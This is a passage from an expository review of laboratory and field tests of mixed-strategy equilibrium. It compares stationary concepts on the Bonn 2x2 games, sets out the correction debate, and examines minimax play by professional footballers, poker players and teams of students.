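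The 864 participants, students at the University of Bonn, formed 108 groups of eight. Each group had four row players and four column players, whom the computer rematched at random in each of 200 rounds. Everyone knew the payoffs and saw their opponent's choice after each round. Each group played only one game, with 12 groups playing each constant-sum game and 6 playing each of the others. Since nobody played against anyone from another group, the groups were statistically independent.

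The first constant-sum game shows how the theories differ. Payoffs are in points, worth 1.6 euro cents each:

| | Column: left | Column: right |
|---|---|---|
| Row: up | 10, 8 | 0, 18 |
| Row: down | 9, 9 | 10, 8 |

In Nash equilibrium, the row player chooses up with probability 1/11 and the column player chooses left with probability 10/11. Quantal response equilibrium also allows for mistakes by the players, with the same precision parameter for all twelve games.

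In action-sampling equilibrium, players remember a few of their opponents' past choices and pick the best reply to that sample, tossing a coin if there is a tie. Up is better for the row player only if the column player goes left more than 10/11 of the time. With a sample of 12, she therefore chooses up only if she has seen left at least 11 times. Likewise, the column player chooses left only if he has seen down at least 11 times. In equilibrium, each player's choice frequencies produce the other's. If column players go left 70.5 per cent of the time, 9 per cent of samples contain at least 11 lefts, so row players choose up 9 per cent of the time and down 91 per cent. Column players then see at least 11 downs in 70.5 per cent of their samples, so they choose left 70.5 per cent of the time.

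Payoff-sampling equilibrium, which Osborne and Rubinstein proposed in 1998, requires less knowledge. Players recall an equal number of their own past payoffs from each action and choose the action with the higher total.

Selten himself proposed impulse balance equilibrium, which does not involve optimising. After a round, a player who would have earned more with the other action feels an impulse towards it equal to the payoff missed. In equilibrium, a player's average impulses towards the two actions are equal. Any shortfall from the amount the player could have guaranteed with a pure strategy is a loss and counts double.

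In the example, the row player can secure 9 points by choosing down. The theory gives losses their extra weight by halving gains above that level, so 10 becomes 9.5. Choosing up against right then costs her 9.5, and choosing down against left costs her 0.5. The column player can secure 8, so his 18 becomes 13 and his 9 becomes 8.5. Choosing left against up costs him 5, and choosing right against down costs him 0.5. With p for the probability of up and q for left, the impulses balance when

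9.5 × p(1 − q) = 0.5 × (1 − p)q for the row player,

5 × pq = 0.5 × (1 − p)(1 − q) for the column player.

Let the odds of up, p/(1 − p), be x and the odds of left, q/(1 − q), be y. The first equation gives x = y/19 and the second gives xy = 1/10, so y² = 1.9. Then y is 1.38 and x is 0.073, so left is played 58 per cent of the time and up 6.8 per cent.

The table compares the theories with the averages that Chmura, Goerg and Selten (2012), in *Learning in experimental 2 × 2 games*, give for the same groups. The precision of 1 is a round number for illustration:

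| First game | Up | Left |
|---|---|---|
| Nash equilibrium | 9.1% | 90.9% |
| Quantal response, precision 1 | 4.3% | 62.8% |
| Action-sampling, 12 observations | 9.0% | 70.5% |
| Payoff-sampling, 6 payoffs per action | 7.1% | 64.3% |
| Impulse balance | 6.8% | 58.0% |
| Observed | 7.9% | 69.0% |

Nash equilibrium is almost right about the row players and wrong by 22 percentage points about the column players.

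Selten and Chmura scored each theory by the average squared distance between its prediction and each group's frequencies, giving the twelve games equal weight. Impulse balance fitted best, followed by payoff-sampling, action-sampling, quantal response and Nash, though the difference between the first two was not statistically significant. All three newer theories fitted significantly better than quantal response equilibrium, which hardly improved on Nash.

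### The correction and the reply

In *A Correction and Re-Examination of 'Stationary Concepts for Experimental 2x2 Games'* (2009), Brunner, Camerer and Goeree reanalysed the data and found errors in the calculations. After they corrected these errors, Nash equilibrium still clearly fitted worst, but the other four theories fitted about equally well. They published the result in 2011 as *Stationary Concepts for Experimental 2 X 2 Games*.

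Such errors affected the original treatment of quantal response equilibrium, in which Selten and Chmura reported a best-fitting precision of 8.84. At that value players make very few mistakes, and the prediction for left in the first game is 88 per cent, almost the same as the Nash prediction. The prediction at a precision of 1 is much closer to what people did. The correction also changed the best sample size for action-sampling from 7 to 12. Selten and Chmura had presented 7 as a natural choice because it matched a famous estimate of how many items people can hold in short-term memory, and the corrected size does not have that support.

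The averages in Chmura and colleagues' paper are enough to check most of the new ranking. The table gives the typical distance between prediction and play, calculated as the square root of the average squared distance over the games:

| Theory | Constant-sum games | Other games | All twelve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal mixing | 0.33 | 0.29 | 0.31 |
| Nash equilibrium | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.16 |
| Quantal response, precision 1 | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.07 |
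| Action-sampling, 12 observations | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.06 |
| Impulse balance | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.06 |

The gap between Nash and the theories below it is far larger than any of the gaps between those theories.

In their reply, Selten and Chmura, joined by Sebastian Goerg, accepted the corrections but not the conclusion that the four theories performed equally well. They ran a new test that makes weaker assumptions about the data and counted differences as significant up to the 10 per cent level. Both sampling theories did better than quantal response equilibrium over all twelve games, and no comparison favoured quantal response. Impulse balance did better than the sampling theories in the non-constant-sum games and worse in the constant-sum games, with no significant difference overall.

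The two sides also disagreed about loss aversion, which only impulse balance includes. Brunner and colleagues found, in data from other experiments, that the other theories, apart from Nash, fit better than impulse balance once they too gave losses extra weight. Selten and Chmura replied that in their own twelve games the same change made Nash and both sampling theories fit worse and made no significant difference overall for quantal response. Selten and Chmura also objected that one of the comparisons used only eight groups playing four very similar games.

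Their evidence on this point is broader, covering twelve varied games and 108 groups. Impulse balance fits worse without loss aversion, so the evidence does not show that loss aversion is unimportant. The theory's success seems to depend on combining loss aversion with the impulse balance condition.

Adjustable parameters further complicate the comparison. Across the data sets in the exchange, the best precision for quantal response ranged from 0 to 3.62, and the best sample size for action-sampling ranged from 1 to 12. A researcher predicting behaviour in a new game would not know which value to use. Impulse balance has no adjustable parameters, which makes its equal performance more impressive. However, its double weight on losses is also a choice, and Selten used two pilot games to develop the theory, although the comparison excludes them.

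Nash equilibrium ranked low in every version of the analysis. It still predicted play much better than equal mixing did, and in each of the twelve games average play was closer to Nash equilibrium than equal mixing was. A line fitted to these games in the same way as for the ten random games has a slope of about 0.5. As in the random games, play was further from equilibrium in the more lopsided games, but the pattern is much weaker here.

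Erev and colleagues found a steeper slope than the earlier literature. They suggest that differences in procedure added noise to the earlier results and hid the strength of the relationship. But such noise would scatter the games around the line without flattening it on average. The twelve Bonn games also shared a single procedure, but their slope is close to the earlier 0.55.

More likely, something in the ten-game design kept players further from equilibrium. Its players won or lost by lottery, which makes it harder to learn which action is better, whereas the Bonn students earned a known number of points for each outcome. Erev and colleagues themselves cite evidence that lottery payoffs slowed learning in a repeated prisoner's dilemma.

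The two experiments also matched opponents differently. The fixed pairs in the ten-game study played further from minimax than the rematched groups in the twelve-game study. Selten and Chmura had thought that fixed pairs might play closer to minimax, because people who meet the same opponent a hundred times worry about being predictable. Since the experiments differed in several ways, this comparison cannot isolate the effect of matching.

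### Cycles in group play

All five theories predict fixed frequencies, so none describes movement from round to round. Xu, Wang and Wang (2012), in *Periodic frequencies of the cycles in 2× 2 games*, looked for such movement in the Bonn data. For each round, they recorded the share of the four row players who chose up and the share of the four column players who chose left. Each share has five possible values, so a group's position in a round is one of 25 points on a square grid, and its positions over the session form a path between these points.

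To count cycles, they drew a line from the equilibrium to the edge of the square. They added one each time the path crossed the line clockwise and subtracted one each time it crossed counterclockwise. If everyone chose independently with fixed probabilities, a move from one point to another would be as likely as the reverse move, so the count would average zero.

In all twelve games the average count was clockwise, the direction expected if players adjust to each other's choices. The result was statistically significant in every game but one. The number of net cycles in 200 rounds ranged from 1.3 to 12.0 across games. Two players who each replied to the other's last choice would cycle faster, completing a cycle every four rounds. The cycles were about as frequent in the second hundred rounds as in the first, and they did not shrink, so they were not just a feature of early learning.

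These cycles are stronger evidence of learning than ordinary serial correlation. People who repeat their last choice too often, whatever their opponents do, fail a test of serial independence, but their group would still be as likely to move one way round the square as the other. A group moves consistently in one direction only if at least some players respond to what the other side has been doing. Quantal response equilibrium can explain neither the cycles nor serial correlation.

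Cycles were more frequent in games whose equilibrium is close to equal mixing. Xu and colleagues compared the observed cycle frequencies with replicator dynamics, a model from evolutionary biology in which the share of players using an action grows faster the more that action earns above the average. The model predicted fairly well which games would have more cycles, but its standard version greatly overestimated their number. A version that divides the growth rate by average earnings was closer, but in several games it still predicted about twice as many cycles as occurred.

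Xu and colleagues were puzzled that the equilibrium's distance from equal mixing predicted the cycles about as well as the model did. The design of the games explains this. Near equilibrium, the standard model's frequency is

√[p(1 − p) × q(1 − q) × C × D] / 2π cycles per round,

where p and q are the equilibrium probabilities. C is the sum of the two amounts that the row player can gain by choosing the better action, one against left and one against right, and D is the same sum for the column player. In the first game C is 1 + 10 and D is 10 + 1, and both sums are 11 in all the other games as well. The predicted frequency therefore depends only on p and q, and it is highest when both are one half. To separate the two explanations, an experimenter would have to change the size of the payoff differences while keeping the equilibrium the same.

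### Individuals behind the averages

With random rematching, a group can be in equilibrium even if none of its members plays the equilibrium mixture. Suppose one of the four row players in the first game chooses up 4/11 of the time and the other three never do. A column player who meets one of them at random still faces up with probability 1/11, and so has the same best replies as if all four played the equilibrium mixture. Opponents' best replies depend on the group's average, which is also what the five theories predict. Selten and Chmura state that they do not assume that players in the same role behave alike or that anyone keeps to one mixture for 200 rounds.

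Chmura and colleagues report that participants repeated their previous choice 74 per cent of the time. If everyone had chosen independently each round with the average frequencies for their game and role, the figure would have been about 60 per cent. Some of the excess could come from people who chose independently each round but with different mixtures, since a person who nearly always chooses up will often repeat that choice. To explain all of it, individual mixtures would have to vary around the average with a standard deviation of about 26 percentage points. Either people differed that much or many of them repeated their choices more often than independent randomisation would produce. Both are departures from minimax that cannot be detected from group frequencies.

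Theories that predict a group's average choices well may fail to predict individual choices. Chmura and colleagues turned the stationary theories into learning rules and simulated groups of players who followed each rule. Groups that learned by action-sampling or from impulses ended up close to the observed averages. The researchers then used each rule to predict every participant's next choice from that person's own history.

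Action-sampling did worse in this second test than a forecast that repeated the average frequency for the game. The best predictor was a version of experience-weighted attraction, the hybrid of reinforcement and belief learning that Okano also tested. But in the simulations, groups using this rule chose each action between 40 and 60 per cent of the time in every game, including the first, where real row players chose up in only 8 per cent of rounds.

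## Professional athletes and card players in the laboratory

Professional athletes seem to play closer to minimax in their own sport than students do in the laboratory. Walker and Wooders collected the first serves from ten men's tennis matches, eight of them championship finals, and sorted them into 40 series by who served and from which side of the court. The servers won 64 per cent of points after serving to the receiver's left and 65 per cent after serving to the right. The two rates differed significantly in only one series, where chance would produce two, and the joint test gave a p-value of 0.85. The order of the serves fitted minimax less well. Five series failed the runs test, and the 40 series together had too many runs, with a p-value of 0.001, which means the servers switched direction more often than they would have in random play.

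Gauriot and colleagues later applied their randomised Fisher test to nearly 500,000 serves from more than 3,000 matches. Despite the large sample, none of the repeated random draws gave a p-value below 0.05 for men's first serves, but 45 per cent did for women's. Because the test of win rates measures the receiver's play, they also divided the matches by the receiver's ranking. In women's matches, win rates fitted the theory when the receiver ranked in the upper half, but clearly did not when she ranked in the lower half. The sides that servers chose were serially correlated for both men and women, more strongly for women. One possible reason is that men lose more by serving predictably, since 8.7 per cent of their first serves are aces, compared with 4.4 per cent of women's.

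Play in other sports fits minimax less well. Kovash and Levitt (2009), in *Professionals Do Not Play Minimax*, found that baseball pitchers throw too many fastballs and that American football teams pass too rarely.

Students in an experiment lack professional athletes' years of practice, but they also play a different game, and researchers often apply a more sensitive test to their choices. An experimenter can separate the effect of practice from the effects of the game and the test by having professionals play the laboratory games.

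### Footballers and the penalty-kick game

In *Experientia docet*, Palacios-Huerta and Volij (2008) tested minimax randomisation in the laboratory with professional footballers from Spanish clubs. A penalty kick resembles a two-by-two game because the kicker and goalkeeper each choose a side, and the goalkeeper must choose before seeing where the ball goes. Palacios-Huerta had already found that kickers in real matches scored equally often with each choice and that their choices were serially independent.

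The payoffs in the laboratory version came from success rates in professional penalties. In equilibrium, one player divides the two actions about 36:64 and the other about 55:45. Scoring chances like these, for example, would give such an equilibrium:

| | Keeper: left | Keeper: right |
|---|---|---|
| Kicker: left | 60% | 95% |
| Kicker: right | 90% | 70% |

By the formulas for a two-by-two game, the kicker should go left with probability 4/11, or 36 per cent, and the keeper should go right with probability 6/11, or 55 per cent. The kicker then scores 79 per cent of the time. The kicker's role provides the better test of minimax because, over 200 rounds, a chi-square test would reject minimax for nearly every kicker who chose a side by tossing a coin, but for only about a quarter of keepers who did.

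The professionals played very close to equilibrium. They earned about the same payoff from each action, and their choices were serially independent. College students played far from equilibrium. In a later comparison, Levitt and colleagues report that none of the professionals missed the equilibrium frequency by more than five percentage points, and that the test did not reject equal win rates for any of them.

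Palacios-Huerta and Volij then used O'Neill's card game, which none of the players had seen before. Each pair played 200 rounds without changing roles. The professionals' average frequencies were almost exactly those of minimax:

| | Joker | Other three cards |
|---|---|---|
| Minimax | 40% | 20%, 20%, 20% |
| Professional footballers | 39.8% | 20.0%, 19.8%, 20.4% |

About 5 per cent of the individual players failed the chi-square test, about as many as expected by chance. The students were again much further from minimax. As far as Levitt and colleagues knew, this was the first laboratory experiment in which people chose actions in the equilibrium proportions and in a serially independent order.

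Palacios-Huerta and Volij attribute the difference to skills that the footballers learned in their sport and carried over to the laboratory. The results from O'Neill's game are stronger evidence for a general skill than those from the penalty-kick game, where a player could do well by repeating proportions learned on the pitch. Minimax play in O'Neill's game requires choosing the Joker 40 per cent of the time, a proportion that players would not have learned from football.

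Levitt and colleagues note that amateur footballers in the experiment, who played at college, also came close to minimax. A professional career therefore cannot explain why both amateurs and professionals did so. The explanation may be experience of the game at a lower level, or football may attract people who are already good at this kind of task.

### Poker players, bridge players and American footballers

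Levitt, List and Reiley (2010) tested whether the result holds for other professionals. They chose poker players because poker rewards unpredictable play, and bridge players because mixed strategies have almost no role in bridge. If skill at randomising transfers to the laboratory, poker players should come closer to minimax than bridge players and students.

The experimenters recruited 130 poker players at the 2006 World Series of Poker in Las Vegas and 46 students at the University of Arizona. The poker players averaged 25 hours of play a week, and 11 had won a major tournament title. Each pair sat at a table and played 150 rounds with ordinary playing cards, swapping roles after 75. Students received 25 cents for each win, and poker players received a dollar.

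One of the games was hide-and-seek, a version of Pursue-Evade in which players choose a red or a black card. A roll of a die decided some of the rounds. Under minimax, both the pursuer and the evader should choose red with probability 2/3. Students chose it in 61 per cent of rounds and poker players in only 56 per cent, which is closer to an even split than to the minimax frequency.

The chi-square test rejected minimax for more than half of the individuals in each role. The joint test rejected it for at least three quarters of the pairs, and in about a third of pairs neither player's choices were consistent with minimax. Nearly a third of the students and about a quarter of the poker players chose red less than half the time. Win rates were unequal for over 60 per cent of both groups. The order of choices fit minimax better, as only about 20 per cent of players failed the runs test. Those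 who failed were at least as likely to switch too rarely as too often.

In O'Neill's game, average choice frequencies were closer to the minimax prediction, as they had been for O'Neill's own players. On average, students and poker players chose each card within a few percentage points of the minimax frequency. Tests on individual players still rejected minimax for between 20 and 45 per cent of them, depending on the group and role. The poker players were no closer to minimax than bridge professionals, who also departed from it systematically.

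These results left open the possibility that footballers have a skill that card players lack, so Levitt and colleagues had 32 people play O'Neill's game in the locker rooms of three American professional clubs, the Los Angeles Galaxy, Chivas USA and Real Salt Lake. The group's averages were further from minimax than those of the students or poker players. As row players, the footballers chose the Joker 43 per cent of the time and one of the other cards only 17 per cent. One footballer never played one of the cards that a minimax player would choose 20 per cent of the time. A minimax player would leave out that card in about one in 20 million sessions of 75 rounds.

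The next table shows how many players missed the minimax frequency of at least one action by about ten percentage points or more. The last column gives the approximate share of true minimax players who would do so by chance:

| Players | Game and role | Observed | By chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poker players | Hide-and-seek, pursuer | 75% | 7% |
| Poker players | Hide-and-seek, evader | 57% | 7% |
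| American footballers | O'Neill's game, row | 63% | 15% |
| American footballers | O'Neill's game, column | 25% | 15% |
| Spanish footballers | O'Neill's game | 5% | under 1% |

The last column is lower for the Spanish footballers because they played 200 rounds in one role, compared with 75 in the American tests. The shorter sessions also made the American tests less powerful, which makes the greater number of rejections there more notable.

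### Poker players against computers

Poker players might depart from minimax because they expect their opponents to make mistakes they can exploit. To test this, Levitt and colleagues had 34 of the players play both games against a computer, again for 75 rounds in each role.

For 21 of these players, the computer was programmed to punish departures from minimax. In hide-and-seek, it worked as follows:

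1. For the first 15 rounds, the computer chose at random with the minimax probabilities.
2. It then used a logit regression to predict the person's next choice from up to three previous choices by each side, and worked out the best reply.
3. In rounds 16 to 35, it gave equal weight to this best reply and to the minimax mixture.
4. From round 36, the best reply had a weight of three quarters.

The experimenters told the players that the computer would play the theoretically correct strategy and exploit any departure from it, so the players had a reason to play minimax.

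The players still did not follow minimax. If anything, more of them failed the runs test than when they had played other people. Levitt and colleagues conclude that the departures were not due only to a belief that opponents would make mistakes. This seems right, but the players may have been unable to work out the correct mixture. Even after being told that an opponent would punish mistakes, they still had to calculate that they should play red two thirds of the time.

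The players' mistakes also lost them few rounds. Since everyone spent half the rounds in each role, two perfect players would each win 50 per cent on average. People won 49.6 per cent of rounds in hide-and-seek and 48.5 per cent in O'Neill's game. Over about 3,150 rounds per game, chance could account for both shortfalls, so the players had little sign from their results that they were making mistakes.

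The other 13 players faced a naive program that chose each action equally often. They won 57.5 per cent of rounds in O'Neill's game but only 50.9 per cent in hide-and-seek. To exploit this program, a player has to behave differently in the two roles. In O'Neill's game, the column player should always play the Joker, which wins 75 per cent of the time, and the row player should never play it, which wins 50 per cent, for an average of 62.5 per cent. A player who uses the same mixture in both roles wins half the rounds.

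A score of 57.5 per cent therefore implies that the players used the Joker about 60 percentage points more often as the column player than as the row player, which gained them most of the available advantage. In hide-and-seek, using the same mixture in both roles also wins half the rounds. The players' score of 50.9 per cent is within chance variation of that, so there is no clear sign that they exploited the program.

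(Levitt and colleagues give 75 per cent as the best possible result in hide-and-seek. With an equilibrium of 2/3 for both players and equal time in each role, nobody could average more than 62.5 per cent. A win rate of 75 per cent would be possible only for the evader.)

The mistake may have been easier to see in O'Neill's game. A column player whose Joker wins three times out of four can notice the pattern from results alone, whereas in hide-and-seek the outcome also depends on the roll of a die. The same people learned to exploit an opponent in one game but not in the other, so it is hard to say that they had or lacked a single skill.

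### Why the two groups of footballers differed

Levitt and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that professionals can randomise in a familiar setting but do not connect it with the laboratory task. They asked 12 of the American footballers whether the game reminded them of any other, and none mentioned penalty kicks. They asked the other 20 directly about the comparison with penalties:

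| Answer | Players |
|---|---|
| No comparison | 4 |
| Thought of penalties only after the question | 2 |
| Somewhat comparable | 9 |
| Comparable | 5 |

These answers fit the explanation, but they do not show why the Spanish footballers did so much better. O'Neill's game does not look like a penalty kick to a Spanish player either. Explaining the difference this way would require evidence that the Spanish players did connect the game with penalty kicks, and the questionnaire covered only the Americans.

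The American players may also have had less of the relevant skill. Few professional footballers take penalties in matches, and 44 per cent of those in the American experiment said they used a pure strategy for penalties, such as always kicking left. Palacios-Huerta and Volij put a goalkeeper in every pair, but Levitt and colleagues had only five among their 32 players, so most pairs had none.

They concede several other differences between the experiments. Their players knew the number of rounds in advance, played against teammates and sat in a locker room instead of a university laboratory. No screen hid the backs of a player's cards from the opponent. None of these changes affects the minimax prediction, but some could affect how people play. For example, teammates may care less about beating each other, and a player who can see the backs of the opponent's cards may try to guess a card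 from its position.

The shorter sessions are a less convincing explanation, because Levitt and colleagues found similar departures from minimax early and late in play. Only an experiment that changed one of these conditions at a time, with players from the same clubs, could show which mattered. The American results are good evidence that professional experience does not reliably produce minimax play in the laboratory, but weaker evidence that the Spanish result was a fluke.

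### Frequencies that are too close to the prediction

Wooders re-examined the Spanish results in 2010 and raised a different objection, that many of the professionals' choice frequencies were too close to equilibrium to have come from independent random choices.

Players could produce such a close fit without choosing independently in each round. Suppose five people each shuffle a pack of four Jokers and six number cards, then play the cards in order over ten rounds of O'Neill's game. All five would play the Joker exactly 40 per cent of the time, which five independent minimax players would do only about once in a thousand times. But an opponent who kept count would know the tenth card in advance, and often the ninth as well.

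A player with a pack like this would also pass the runs test as often as a minimax player, because the pack is randomly shuffled. The professionals could therefore have had the right frequencies and passed the test of serial independence without choosing independently.

Comparing the two halves of a session can distinguish a fixed number of Jokers from independent choices. If a ten-round session has exactly four Jokers and three come up in the first five rounds, only one is left for the last five, so playing too many in one half always means playing too few in the other. When choices are independent, the frequency in one half gives no information about the frequency in the other.

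Wooders found that the professionals' Joker frequencies in the two halves of the experiment were negatively correlated. Okano reports that, within each half, more of these frequencies were far from minimax than chance would produce. The students' Joker frequencies in the two halves were positively correlated, as one would expect if each student played roughly the same non-minimax mixture throughout.

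The comparison by Levitt and colleagues contains another sign of the close fit. No professional in the penalty-kick game missed the equilibrium frequency by more than five percentage points. Over 200 rounds, about 15 per cent of minimax players would miss by more than that by chance, and over fewer rounds the share would be higher. A group of 40 minimax players would have about six such misses on average, and fewer than one in 500 such groups would have none.

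The objection justifies rejecting the minimax hypothesis, but much of what Palacios-Huerta and Volij found still stands. Their professionals were much closer to the equilibrium proportions than their students were, and a player cannot stay unusually close to 40 per cent Jokers without some sense of the equilibrium proportion. Players who only tried to use the cards equally often would have played the Joker about 25 per cent of the time.

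The shifts between halves would not necessarily have made the professionals lose many more rounds, either. Suppose a column player in O'Neill's game uses the Joker 45 per cent of the time in the first half and 35 per cent in the second. A row player who knew this from the start could win 45 per cent of rounds in the first half by always playing the Joker, and 43 per cent in the second by always playing number cards. On average, that is about four percentage points more than the 40 per cent a row player would win against minimax play, and a real opponent would first have to notice the change.

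How the footballers found the right proportions remains unexplained. Their sport might have taught them to avoid being predictable, but not which proportions to use in an unfamiliar card game. They could have learned these from wins and losses during the session, but other players have had similar opportunities and not come nearly as close to them.

### Teams of two students

Two students working together may play closer to minimax than one student alone. Okano (2008), in *Minimax Play by Teams*, compared 36 teams of two with 36 individuals, all students at the University of Tokyo. Each team played O'Neill's game against the same opposing team throughout, and each individual played against the same individual. Team members shared a computer and discussed every choice. Each person earned 50 yen per win, whether playing alone or in a team. The sessions had 150 rounds, but Okano analysed only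 the first 132 because of a computer fault.

The averages for teams and individuals were both within one or two percentage points of minimax. The difference appeared in the separate tests of each decision-maker:

| | Teams | Individuals | Expected under minimax |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failed the test of choice frequencies | 3 of 36 | 8 of 36 | 1.8 |
| Failed the test of equal win rates | 3 of 36 | 8 of 36 | 1.8 |
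| Failed the runs test | 5 of 36 | 3 of 36 | 1.8 |
| Joint p-value, choice frequencies | 0.27 | 0.0004 | |
| Joint p-value, equal win rates | 0.46 | 0.00006 | |

The teams' frequencies and win rates were consistent with minimax, unlike the individuals'. The frequency and win-rate results are largely one finding, because in O'Neill's game a gap in one player's win rates comes from the other player's use of the Joker. The difference between teams and individuals is also less certain than it appears from the p-values. If there were no real difference, a split at least as uneven as 3 and 8 rejections would still occur nearly one time in five.

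Okano believes that individuals struggle to notice when their choices are unprofitable and that discussion helps teams notice. In pairs of individuals, both players were more likely than usual to play the Joker if both had played it in the previous round, so the column player tended to lose with the same card twice in a row. Teams did not show this pattern. But Okano's regression pools all the pairs, and the pattern could also arise because some pairs played the Joker more than others throughout the session. Double Jokers would then follow each other more often in the pooled data even if every choice were independent.

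A simpler explanation is that teams average out their members' errors. If one member would play the Joker too often and the other too rarely, a compromise will be closer to 40 per cent even if neither understands the game. When two people's errors are unrelated, averaging them halves the variance. The individuals' chi-square statistics totalled 164, compared with the 108 expected under minimax. Halving the excess would give about 136 for the teams. Their actual total was 117, within chance variation of that figure, so averaging could explain the result even if teams reason no better than individuals.

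The teams' advantage also did not clearly carry over to other games. In the five-action game described earlier, teams failed the frequency test about as often as individuals did over the whole session. Okano also tried hide-and-seek and matches between teams and individuals, but could not conclusively explain why teams had done better.

Okano later applied Wooders's tests to the same data and found that the teams did not resemble the professional footballers. The teams' frequencies were spread around equilibrium about as widely as minimax implies, whereas many of the footballers' frequencies had been too close to it. In each half of the session, only one team in 36 failed the frequency test.

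The teams also showed no sign of correcting themselves between halves. Of the 36 teams, 19 went from playing the Joker too often to playing it too rarely or the reverse, about as many as independent choices would produce. The correlation between the teams' Joker frequencies in the two halves was 0.11, which is not significantly different from zero. For individuals it was 0.71, so most of them kept to their own mixture, whether or not it was the minimax one.

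The footballers did better than the student teams on serial independence, at least by the runs test. The 36 student teams together failed that test, with an average p-value of 0.012 over repeated random draws, and most of the teams that failed individually had repeated their choices too often. Okano suggests that athletes may owe some of their skill to working in teams, since coaches and analysts help them prepare. But the student teams' choices were not serially independent, so teamwork cannot fully explain how professionals learn to randomise.
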